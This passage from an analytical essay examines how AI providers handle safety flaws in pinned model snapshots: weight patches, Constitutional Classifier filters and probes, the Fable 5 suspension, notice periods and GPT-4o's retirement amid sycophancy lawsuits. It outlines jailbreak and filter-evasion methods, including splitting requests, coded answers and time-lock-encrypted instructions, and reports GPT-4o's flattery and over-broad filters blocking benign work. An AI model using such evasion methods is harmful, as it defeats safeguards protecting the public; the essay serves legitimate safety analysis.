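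That was a bug fix, and the changelog from October 2023 to August 2026 records no safety change to the weights of a dated snapshot. But a company could make such a change without recording it, and blogs often claim that this happens. For example, genesisclawbot's *GPT-4o-2024-08-06 Isn't Frozen* (2026) says that the snapshot in its title changed in January 2025, and quotes a clause, supposedly from OpenAI's terms, that allows updates to the underlying models. Its main evidence for the change is an anonymous Reddit comment, and the site that published it sells a service that monitors models for changes.

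The post also claims that OpenAI can't patch the alias gpt-4o without changing the dated snapshot. But in January 2026 OpenAI pointed several aliases at newer snapshots and told customers who wanted the previous ones to use their dated names, which makes the claim doubtful. The Reddit user may well have seen the model's answers change, but a new filter, a new instruction or a server fault could have caused that. There is no confirmed case of either company patching a pinned snapshot's weights for safety while keeping its name.

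### Can a model have a long-term-support release?

Software companies offer a compromise to customers who want security fixes but no other changes. Ubuntu, a free operating system, has long-term-support releases that a business can run for years. These releases receive security fixes, while most new features go into later ones. The insurer would probably be happy with a model on those terms.

This works for software because engineers can often fix a security flaw by changing a few lines of code, and can see which other parts of the program use those lines. They can then copy the fix from the newest release into an old one. Nobody knows how to copy a fix that way between language models. OpenAI couldn't have copied the June version's resistance to jailbreaks into the March version and been sure that the square brackets would stay the same. A provider could promise only that a patched model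 will pass certain tests, for example that its answers will change from right to wrong on fewer than 0.5% of a customer's sample cases.

Even a patch that breaks a few cases may be better for the customer than an upgrade. A customer that upgrades to get a safety fix also gets every other change made since its snapshot. OpenAI released GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4, 5.5 and 5.6 between November 2025 and July 2026, a faster pace than the one or two major versions a year that Arif and colleagues assume. The new model may also be no safer for the customer's purposes. Zang's *Your model upgrade just broke your agent's safety* describes a customer whose software resisted 94% of attempts to slip it hostile instructions when it ran on GPT-4o, but 71% after it moved to GPT-4.1. The figures cover only this customer and come from a test by Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for such tests.

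The security argument is a good reason not to leave an unsafe version on sale for attackers to choose, but it doesn't justify keeping the old name for the patched version. The provider could give the patched snapshot a new dated name and offer an alias that moves to a new snapshot only for safety fixes. Customers who chose the alias would get the patch automatically, and the rest would have until a set date to test it and switch.

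Such a release would be hard to maintain because each patch can weaken the ones before it. It may be safer to start from the original weights each time and train on all the failures found so far, though this takes more compute as the list grows. Training, testing and giving customers notice would also take weeks, and the jailbreak would still work on the old snapshot until then unless the provider blocked it some other way.

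## The case for fixing the problem with filters outside the model

A filter lets the provider respond to a jailbreak without changing the weights of the model that drafts the insurer's letters. Claims that pass the filter get the same drafts as in the insurer's tests, so the only damage the filter can do is to block something harmless.

The provider can also measure that damage before it affects any customer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic ran a new filter on real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in "shadow" mode, recording what the filter would have blocked without blocking it. The filter would have blocked 0.05% of requests.

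### From a written policy to a working filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Anthropic paper, describes how to build such a filter. The process starts with a "constitution", a written list of what people may and may not ask for. In the paper's chemical weapons example, permitted requests include explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, while forbidden ones include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. The constitution lists permitted requests to stop the filter from treating chemistry itself as suspicious.

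A language model with no safety training then writes requests under each heading and answers to them. The researchers translate these, reword them and wrap them in known jailbreaks, so that the filter learns to recognise the same content in different forms. They also have a model invent new attacks, and add ordinary harmless text. They then fine-tune a language model on the whole collection to tell harmful text from harmless.

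They build two classifiers in this way. One checks the request before the main model starts work. The other checks the answer as it appears, and after each token it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. The system cuts the answer off at the first token *k* for which

$$\Pr(\text{harmful}\mid t_1,\dots,t_k) > \theta$$

Here the *t*s are the tokens so far, and θ is a threshold that the provider chooses. A lower threshold stops more jailbreaks but also more harmless answers. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers, threw out those that exceeded preset limits on blocking harmless text, and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks. One limit was that the filters could add no more than half a percentage point to the refusal rate on harmless conversations of several turns.

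A filter of this kind is quicker to fix than the model it protects. To block the malware jailbreak, engineers would add the reported attack and variations on it to the training data, retrain the classifier and set a new threshold. The classifier only sorts text into two groups, so nobody needs to check whether it can still process claim files.

A filter also works on text, so it isn't tied to one model's weights. Sharma and colleagues made their improved classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, and used them to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If five of the provider's snapshots share the malware jailbreak, one filter can cover all five. Patching the weights would take five rounds of training, each with its own negative flips.

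### How well Anthropic's filters have worked

Anthropic tested the chemical weapons filters on 10,000 jailbreak prompts that it had generated automatically. It reported that 86% of the prompts succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the filters and 4.4% succeeded with them. The filters also raised the refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 ordinary Claude.ai conversations by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

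A second comparison suggests that the filters prevented far more harmful answers than the model's training did. Sharma and colleagues took a random tenth of the prompts people had used to attack an earlier version of the system. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and a model trained to refuse did so for about 14%. A filter on requests cut this to 2%, and adding a filter on answers cut it to 0.5%. The first two figures are probably so low because the attackers had altered their questions to get past the filters, sometimes so much that the answers were no longer dangerous.

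The paper's best-known result comes from a version of the filters that refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which hardly any business would accept. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack this version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on nearly every dangerous question in a subject. Anthropic estimates that they spent more than 3,000 hours trying. None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got even half of an unguarded model's detail on all ten test questions. As of early 2025, the version with a tolerable refusal rate had faced only automated attacks.

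In a 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues attacked an earlier pair of filters and found that an attacker could split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, or have the model answer in coded language that made sense only alongside the request. They replaced the request filter with one that checks the request and answer together. This setup was harder to beat, but it cost 50% more to run than the old pair.

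Running the full filter on everything takes a lot of computation, so a linear probe checks everything first, and the filter runs only on whatever looks suspicious. As the main model works, it produces large sets of internal numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a danger score. This takes almost no extra computation because the model has to produce those numbers anyway.

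The probe has to judge answers that aren't finished, and dangerous answers often begin innocently. An answer about making a nerve agent and one about treating pesticide poisoning might open with the same sentence. If training penalised errors at every token equally, the probe would learn to score that sentence as 50% dangerous. Cunningham and colleagues average the score over 16 tokens and then weight the error at each position by

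$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

where *z̄* is the averaged score and τ controls how much the high scores dominate. With τ at 1, the setting they used, a position that scores 3 counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −3. The probe therefore pays almost nothing for staying calm during the shared opening, and a great deal for a confident alarm in a harmless answer.

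In the system that guarded Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second filter. The system used about 3.5% as much compute as the old pair of filters. Attackers made 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious vulnerability, which was not universal.

Attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in the old filters in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, they should have found between three and four in the new system, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The new system is probably stronger, but this count isn't enough to establish that. The drop in false positives is also smaller than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues compare their rate of 0.05% with the 2025 figure of 0.38%, but their own version of the old filters refused only 0.073% of traffic.

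The probe depends on one model's internal activations, so a provider with many old snapshots would need a separate probe for each, while the text filter behind the probe can serve them all. Each probe should keep working as long as its snapshot's weights stay frozen.

### Blocking an attack after seeing it once

These filters took months of research, but the insurer's provider has just received a report of a new jailbreak. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how well a filter can learn to block new jailbreaks from only a few examples. The models in the study are old, but the method does not depend on them.

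Peng and colleagues gave the defence one successful example of each of six kinds of jailbreak. A language model wrote about 1,000 imitations of each example, aimed at different harmful requests. The researchers fine-tuned a small guard model on the imitations and on harmless queries, then set its threshold to keep the refusal rate roughly unchanged.

The success rate of new attacks of the same six kinds then fell by a factor of more than 240. For variants the filter had not seen, such as the same trick with a different code, it fell by a factor of about 15. The filter let through an average of 12% of all these attacks when it learned from only the original examples, and 1.3% when it also learned from the imitations.

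The researchers started from the same guard model each time and placed it in front of GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, three models from different companies. This supports the idea that a provider can reuse one filter across its snapshots.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that rapid response requires the provider to find out about successful jailbreaks soon after they happen, and each failure to be fairly harmless by itself. Someone trying to make a chemical weapon needs correct answers to many questions, which gives the provider time to notice. But the jailbreak in the insurer's snapshot produces working malware, and an attacker might need only one good answer.

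### The suspension and repair of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic had to repair a filter while its newest model was off the market. On 9 June it had released two products that share one underlying model. Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with the strictest safeguards Anthropic had ever used. Those safeguards mattered a great deal because Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and than all but the best human experts.

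Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The US government learned of their report, and on 12 June Anthropic received an export-control order covering both models.

Export controls normally restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. This order barred foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including those who worked at Anthropic, from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality on the spot, so it switched both models off for everyone, though CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic's other models stayed available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called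 the order an escalation in the government's use of export controls to restrict access to advanced AI.

The government's reasons are known mostly through Anthropic. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials cited national security in their letter without explaining the concern, and gave only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. As Anthropic understood it, the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all releases of advanced models.

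Anthropic argues that the jailbreak wasn't severe because other models could do the same things. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report, and every model tested could reproduce the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If the tests were fair, Fable 5 gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a commercial interest in getting its product back on sale. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* both covered its account of the jailbreak, but neither quoted an outside expert who had checked it.

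The comparison also leaves open the reasonable worry that the same technique might find easy flaws in one codebase and difficult ones in another. The model underneath Fable 5 could find flaws that other models couldn't. Anthropic replied that its own staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards before launch, and none had found a jailbreak that worked broadly.

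Even so, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in the Amazon report. It says the classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases, and that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says the center's researchers agreed that both sets of safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", but that assessment didn't cover how dangerous the jailbreak had been.

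On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The new classifier fixed the problem, but it also wrongly flags more of customers' harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

The Fable 5 case is the fullest public example of the method that the insurer's provider would use, but the model went offline three days after launch, so few businesses can have built much on it. The jailbreak had also got past safeguards that already included filters, which means the episode was partly a filter failure. Anthropic describes a new classifier and no change to the weights. The order was lifted after 18 days, some of which Anthropic spent reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. Anthropic can move faster when nobody else has to approve. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new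 AI safety fables* noted that by 11 June, two days after the launch, Anthropic had replaced a hidden restriction on AI research questions with a classifier.

### The safety margin

Fable 5 blocks many harmless requests because Anthropic decided that it should. Anthropic sorts requests about computer security into four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware.
- High-risk dual uses, such as breaking into a system to test its defences, which both criminals and security professionals do.
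- Low-risk dual uses, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find.
- Benign uses, such as debugging or fixing a known flaw.

Anthropic wants to block the first two groups and would prefer to allow the others. But a classifier can't separate them exactly, so Anthropic sets the filter to err towards blocking and accepts that it will stop many low-risk requests and some benign ones. The safety margin is the set of probably harmless requests that the filter blocks as a result.

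Because of the margin, a jailbreak that fools the filter only slightly gets the attacker an answer that is unlikely to hurt anyone. Anthropic puts the Amazon technique in this class. A more serious jailbreak goes past the margin and unblocks one harmful task, and a universal jailbreak unblocks a range of them. Anthropic has since proposed a scale that grades jailbreaks partly by breadth.

The insurer's forensic report on a ransomware attack resembles the content that filters are meant to block. Anthropic lists incident response and malware analysis as benign uses that its filters shouldn't block, but a filter could still block the report if the provider has set a wide safety margin that month.

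At launch, Fable 5's filters had the widest margin Anthropic had ever used, and in biology it covered nearly the whole subject. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 got 93.18% right on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 55.56% if refusals count as wrong answers. Anthropic's defence is that it would otherwise have had to hold the model back for weeks or months while it improved the filters, and customers in other fields would have lost out for no reason.

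A provider can also loosen a filter later without changing the model's weights. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company spent several weeks rewriting the biology constitution with expert advice, producing new training data and retraining the classifier. In its tests, biology questions went to the fallback model about 85% less often. A patient can now ask Fable 5 about lab results, but questions about virology, toxicology or the design of molecules still go to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. When Fable 5.1 followed in September, Anthropic again chose a wide safety margin for computer security, though it reported fewer false positives than with Fable 5 at launch.

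Several weeks is a long time if customers' ordinary work is failing. A provider that fears a disaster will naturally tighten a filter quickly and relax it slowly, leaving customers whose harmless requests are blocked to wait.

### What the filter leaves in the weights

A filter stops people from using a dangerous ability, but the ability stays in the weights. For example, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share a model, and the trusted organisations that use Mythos 5 can get help with security work that Fable 5's filters block. In the insurer's case, the snapshot would still be able to write the malware, and the jailbreak would still work on it wherever the filter was missing.

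A filter can fail or be missing for mundane reasons. During the 2025 human test, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues discovered that the classifier had caught the harmful answers, but a software error had let through up to 128 more tokens after it flagged them. A provider that sells the same snapshot through several cloud companies also has to make sure that each one runs the new filter. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the filter.

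Filters also miss some attacks when they are working. Skilled testers have defeated published filters, including an intermediate version of Anthropic's own. They found universal jailbreaks for that version, though it took automated tools and a lot of effort. Anthropic acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences. Its figure of over 99% for Fable 5 covers only the technique in the Amazon report, and an attacker who learns that one version of a technique has stopped working will try another. In Peng and colleagues' tests, the filter did worst on variants.

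Getting round a filter usually makes the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 difficult science questions in the disguises that two successful attacks required. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one disguise and to 32.3% with the other. That loss may be a problem for an attacker who needs the model at its best, although the gap between the two figures suggests that a better disguise would reduce accuracy less.

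Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, go further and prove that for some models, no fast filter can catch every harmful request. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that takes a known amount of time unless you hold a secret. One such puzzle is to find

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

where *n* is the product of two secret prime numbers and "mod *n*" means the remainder after dividing by *n*. Without the primes, the only known way is to square *r*, take the remainder, and do this *t* times in a row. If *r* is 2, *n* is 33 and *t* is 10, ten squarings lead to 16. Someone who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can use a theorem of Euler's to shrink the exponent from 1,024 to 4, and gets 16 straight away. Real puzzles use numbers so large that nobody can guess the primes.

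An attacker who chose the primes can solve the puzzle quickly, use the answer as a key to encrypt a harmful instruction, and hide the encrypted text in the wording of an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle, decrypt the instruction and carry it out. A filter that takes much less time than the model can't solve the puzzle, and without the key it can't tell this prompt from a harmless one.

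The theorem assumes that the filter is much faster than the model and has no access to its weights, and that time-lock puzzles are as slow to solve as cryptographers believe. Ball and colleagues prove only that such a model can exist. They construct one that looks for hidden puzzles and follows the instructions it finds, and they concede that this behaviour may be contrived. They argue, however, that contrived weaknesses have become real ones in the past. In 2016 a thief took more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain by using a flaw that experts had considered to be of only theoretical interest.

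A second theorem covers filters on answers, even those that run longer than the model does. It needs the stranger assumption that whether an answer is harmful depends on something hidden in it that no practical filter could work out.

No provider has a reason to train a snapshot to solve puzzles in its prompts, so the theorem doesn't show that the insurer's filter will fail. Its assumption about speed is realistic, though, because providers use small filters that cost less to run, and a small model can't always interpret what a large one can. Similarly, coded answers got past Anthropic's first filters because the main model had the question and the answer filter didn't. The theorem's assumption about access fits a company that filters somebody else's model better than a provider that filters its own. The theorem doesn't cover Cunningham and colleagues' probe, because the probe uses the model's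 internal numbers.

For pinned models, I think the more important limit is that a filter can only catch harm it can recognise in a piece of text, such as ransomware or instructions for making a nerve agent. The flattery that OpenAI had to remove from GPT-4o is much harder to catch, because agreeing with someone is usually fine and the damage can build up over many turns. A filter strict enough to stop it would probably interrupt many normal conversations.

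Even for malware, it matters how long the filter has to last. If the provider needs it only for the three months it takes to train a safer snapshot and move customers across, attackers have only that long to find a way round it, and the provider can watch for one particular jailbreak. If the old snapshot stays on sale for years with the weakness still in its weights, the filter has to stop every new version of the attack, and the provider has to keep retraining the filter for a model that fewer and fewer customers use.

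## The case for retiring or withdrawing an unsafe version early

Suppose the provider filters out the malware jailbreak, but attackers reword it within a week and the provider has to retrain the filter after every new variant. The provider could instead train the weakness out of the weights, but the insurer would then have to rerun its 3,000 old claims on the patched model, just as it would on a newer one. The old snapshot may then no longer be worth defending. The jailbreak can work for as long as the snapshot is in service, so retiring the snapshot is the only sure way to end the exposure.

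The case for retiring a version early is strongest for harms like flattery, which are hard to catch with filters. A patch that removed the flattery might also remove what customers liked about the model. If neither a filter nor a patch works, the provider has to either keep offering the harmful version or retire it.

Withdrawal is also easier to undo than the harm it prevents. Nobody can recall ransomware once it has been released, but a provider that has kept the weights can put the snapshot back on sale, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 after the government lifted its order.

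But withdrawing one snapshot achieves little if others have the same weakness. If the same jailbreak works on five of the provider's snapshots, attackers can move to the other four when one is withdrawn, and withdrawing all five could take most of the provider's range off the market.

### From restricting one user to shutting down the model

A provider has options short of shutdown. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed a range of measures for dangers that emerge after a model's release. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) summarises the range in five steps, which a company can combine. In the insurer's case they might look like this:

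- Restrictions on users: the provider closes the accounts that used the jailbreak, or serves the snapshot only to customers whose identity it has checked.
- Limits on frequency: it caps the number of requests per day, which slows an attacker who needs many tries but may also hold up the insurer after a storm.
- Restrictions on capabilities or features: it stops the snapshot from running the code it writes.
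- Restrictions on use: it allows the snapshot to draft documents but not to do security work.
- Shutdown: it stops serving the snapshot to anyone.

The early steps suit a weakness that only a few people exploit. They would do nothing about flattery, which puts ordinary users at risk when they ask everyday questions.

O'Brien and colleagues divide the work into preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. Much of it has to happen before anything goes wrong. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* adds that a company needs continuous logging and monitoring, and thresholds for when it will act. Without a threshold, the provider would have to decide whether a jailbreak was bad enough to justify withdrawing the model while customers were asking it not to.

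O'Brien and colleagues name practical obstacles (identifying the threat, monitoring the model and responding to an incident) and two disincentives, harm to the company and coordination problems. The insurer's provider would face both disincentives. It would lose the revenue from the snapshot and some of its reputation for stability. If a rival kept an equally weak model on sale, the provider's customers and the attackers might move to that model.

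### How much notice customers get

A notice period gives the insurer time to test a replacement, but attackers can keep using the jailbreak until it ends. If they make 200 attempts a day and the filter stops 99% of them, two a day succeed, or about 360 over six months, 120 over 60 days and 28 over two weeks.

OpenAI and Anthropic publish minimum notice periods for their own APIs, and AWS and Microsoft do the same for the Bedrock service and for the OpenAI models sold through the Azure cloud, respectively. Google doesn't state a fixed period for its cloud service. It announces a version's retirement date once the next stable version is out, and blocks new access to the old version a month before that date.

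| Company | Minimum notice before retirement |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialised variants and image models, and possibly only 2 weeks for previews |
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models |
| Microsoft | 60 days for generally available models |
| AWS | 6 months for most models, 45 days for others |
| Google | No fixed period |

OpenAI's notice periods apply "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". In August 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* also included a promise of "as much notice as reasonably possible" in such cases, but that sentence was gone by mid-November. Anthropic lists no safety exception to its 60-day notice period. Customers still can't count on that notice, because Fable 5 became unavailable without it when the export-control order arrived.

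Companies don't always keep to their published periods either. In *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, which covers models launched before 7 September 2026, AWS promises at least six months between warning customers and retiring a model. But the same schedule shows Claude 3.7 Sonnet entering its final stage in London and Mumbai on 10 October 2026 and being retired there on 13 November, 34 days later.

Google has begun to retire some models in a way that customers may not notice. It released gemini-3.7-flash on 13 August 2026, at an introductory price meant to last until the end of the year. On 8 October, Google deprecated the model and announced that requests for it now went to gemini-3.8-flash. Its release notes contain no earlier warning. Software that called 3.7 received answers from 3.8 without an error, though the customer might never have tested the newer model.

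Google gave customers of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash 29 days' notice before redirecting their requests. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of Google's announcements, records that Google deprecated both models on 2 November and will send their requests to newer models from 1 December, at the newer models' prices. Customers will need to rewrite some requests because the newer models don't accept all the old settings. In September, Google had told customers that it would keep serving the 2.5 models "until further notice".

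Google didn't present any of this as a safety measure, but rerouting would be the quickest way to withdraw a dangerous snapshot without an outage, because it would move every request to another model at once. The insurer's handlers would keep receiving drafts, though, and might not know that a different model had written them. If they got an error message instead, the insurer would at least know to stop and run its tests.

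### One snapshot, several retirement dates

Cloud companies often set their own retirement dates, so they can keep selling a model for months after its provider has stopped. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, but AWS has scheduled it to run until 8 January 2027. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaves Anthropic's API on 30 November 2026 and AWS's Bedrock service on 8 April 2027. OpenAI will shut down the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, but in a June schedule Microsoft listed it until 6 February 2027. The gap is wider in Azure's service for the US government, where Microsoft lists GPT-4.1 until 14 October 2027, nine months after OpenAI's retirement date.

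In an ordinary retirement, the insurer could move its claims tool to Bedrock and gain a few months for testing, but attackers could also use Bedrock to gain time after a safety withdrawal. AWS limits this risk by closing a model to new customers once the notice period begins, and existing customers may lose access if they don't use it for 15 days, though an attacker who already has an active account can keep using the model.

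A provider can use its agreements with cloud platforms to extend early withdrawals to their customers. Under AWS's newer policy, GPT-6.1 Sol follows OpenAI's retirement terms, including the exception for safety or compliance. If OpenAI withdrew that model early, the withdrawal should therefore apply to Bedrock customers too. For the older models on its list, AWS tells customers that only AWS's dates apply.

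### The retirement of GPT-4o

GPT-4o is a good test of the argument for withdrawal because some users loved the same warmth that its critics considered dangerous. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update that had made the model especially flattering. When it released GPT-5 that August, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it after some paying users protested. According to OpenAI (2026), these users wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

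In the same month, Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, they alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him to take his own life. OpenAI denied the allegations and argued that Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm.

On 6 November 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more suits in California on behalf of six adults and a teenage boy, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs alleged, in part, that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative, according to the Japanese site 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう ("Remember who did what"), which cites an Associated Press report. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the filings.

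Later suits concern ChatGPT more broadly. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate but coordinated complaints that eight state attorneys general filed on 14 October 2026. Two days later, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more private suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. The complaints are allegations, and OpenAI's reply in the Raine case shows it will contest what caused the harm.

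OpenAI retired GPT-4o in stages. On 18 November 2025 it told developers that chatgpt-4o-latest would leave the API three months later. VentureBeat reported this as the end of API access to GPT-4o, but it affected only that name, and the dated snapshots stayed on sale. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT in 15 days. Business customers kept it a little longer in Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT with a customer's own instructions, as OpenAI explained on its help site. The full sequence, with later dates still planned, was:

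| Version of GPT-4o | Where | Last day or shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
| The version in ChatGPT's menu | ChatGPT | 13 February 2026 |
| chatgpt-4o-latest | OpenAI's API | 17 February 2026 |
| GPT-4o in business customers' Custom GPTs | ChatGPT | 3 April 2026 |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | OpenAI's API | 23 October 2026 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | OpenAI's API | 14 January 2027 |

In its June schedule, Microsoft planned to retire all three dated snapshots earlier, on 1 October 2026. But customers who had fine-tuned the August 2024 snapshot on Azure could keep running their versions until October 2027.

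OpenAI gave two main reasons for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It had built what users liked about GPT-4o into GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including controls for warmth and enthusiasm, and only 0.1% of users still chose the older model each day. That is still 100,000 people for every 100 million users. OpenAI also said that retiring models lets it concentrate on the ones most people use. It didn't mention the lawsuits or any harm to users.

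The plaintiffs allege that the model was unsafe from the start. If they are right, OpenAI left it in ChatGPT for too long, and restoring it in August 2025 prolonged the danger by six months. But their allegations concern why OpenAI released the model, and don't establish why the company retired it.

OpenAI's motive is unclear from the dates. If it had considered the weights too dangerous to sell, it is unlikely to have kept two snapshots in its API for another 11 months. But the harms in the lawsuits came from people talking to ChatGPT, so removing GPT-4o there first would also have made sense as a safety measure. The dated snapshots also probably differed from the version those people had used, because OpenAI kept updating the one in ChatGPT.

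OpenAI gave three months' notice before shutting down the last two GPT-4o snapshots, although its policy promises six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less. It announced the shutdown on 14 October 2026, the day the eight states sued. OpenAI gave no reason for the shorter period, but GPT-4.1 got the same notice on the same day, so a problem specific to GPT-4o is an unlikely explanation.

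The protest in August 2025 matters more to the case for withdrawal than OpenAI's motive does. The people most attached to a flattering model are likely to object most when it is withdrawn, and some of them may be the ones it is harming. A provider that counts complaints will see a reason to bring the model back. Removing the old weights also doesn't guarantee that the flattery will stop. OpenAI deliberately gave GPT-4o's successors more of the warmth that users missed, so it had to make sure they didn't flatter people in the same way.

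### What customers and researchers lose

If the insurer needs three weeks to test a replacement, a same-day withdrawal forces its handlers either to write every letter by hand or to use drafts from a model that nobody at the company has checked. An untested model could cause mistakes in real claims, so a withdrawal meant to protect the public can create a different risk for policyholders. A hospital that relied on the snapshot could face a more serious version of the same problem.

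In March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice before shutting down its Codex models, which wrote computer code. The entry in its deprecation list is dated 20 March, and the shutdown date is 23 March. Anyone running an experiment on Codex had to finish it in that time or find another way to get access. Some access probably continued, because OpenAI lists one of the models, code-davinci-002, again among those due to shut down in January 2024. Microsoft's customers could keep running existing deployments of code-davinci-002 until 5 July 2024, according to the April 2024 version of Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service model deprecations and retirements*.

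The Codex shutdown shows how little time a customer can get. OpenAI's entry gives no reason for the shutdown, so it isn't an example of a safety withdrawal.

When a provider retires a model, researchers may be unable to repeat studies that used it. OpenAI shut down the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 in March 2026 and scheduled the June 2023 snapshot's shutdown for 23 October 2026. Nobody can now rerun or extend Chen and colleagues' comparison of the two through OpenAI's public API, though researchers can still reanalyse the saved answers.

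Anthropic acknowledges this cost. It lists three downsides of retiring models:

- Users who value a particular model have to move to another.
- Researchers lose access for ongoing studies and comparisons between models.
- Retirement creates risks to safety and to model welfare, the possible interests of the AI system itself.

Anthropic hopes to make its past models publicly available again, though it has set no date. If it re-releases them, it will have to decide what to do about old jailbreaks, because the preserved weights will still be vulnerable to them.

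A provider can avoid some of these problems by taking the snapshot off general sale but keeping it available to customers it knows. OpenAI already says some developers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by reserving dedicated computing capacity. AWS also allows private arrangements between a customer and the model's provider. The insurer could use such an arrangement to finish its tests while the provider closed the snapshot to everyone else.

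This would protect other people better than leaving the snapshot on open sale, but some risks would remain. A claimant might still be able to send a jailbreak through the insurer's tool. Reserved capacity is also likely to cost more than a small company can afford. If the problem is flattery, checking the customer's identity helps only if the customer's own users are not the people at risk.

### No clear case of a retirement for safety

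OpenAI's deprecation list, which goes back to June 2022, records no dated snapshot that the company retired early expressly for safety. Where OpenAI gives reasons, they are more ordinary. It cited declining use in September 2025, and reliability and simpler choices for developers for the April 2026 batch. It gave the latter two reasons in an email that a forum user posted under the title *Deprecation notice*. Anthropic's stated reason for retiring models is capacity.

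Both companies also say they retire older models as they release "safer and more capable" ones. That could describe almost any replacement, and doesn't mean they found a particular danger in the old version. The suspension of Fable 5 is closer to a withdrawal over a particular danger, but a government order caused it.

A company might still withdraw a model partly for safety without saying so. OpenAI gives no reason for many of its retirements, and a company facing lawsuits over a model would have a legal incentive not to call it dangerous. There is no public example of OpenAI using its safety exception, so customers can't tell from its record whether they would get a month's warning or an hour's.

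## How much danger an old version adds

In August 2026 the technology news site TechCrunch asked Claude Opus 4.6 for sexually explicit writing ten times. Anthropic prohibits such content, but the model produced it every time, and Begeek's *Claude : des garde-fous sexuels faciles à contourner* (2026) reports that this took little persuasion. An independent researcher in Britain had also found a method, spread over several messages, that worked on the older models Claude Opus 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The versions from Opus 4.7 to Opus 5 resisted this method. According to Bianews' *离谱！道德绑架就能让Claude生成色情内容* (2026), TechCrunch kept full records of its tests, and an outside AI safety researcher who reviewed them at its request found them reasonable.

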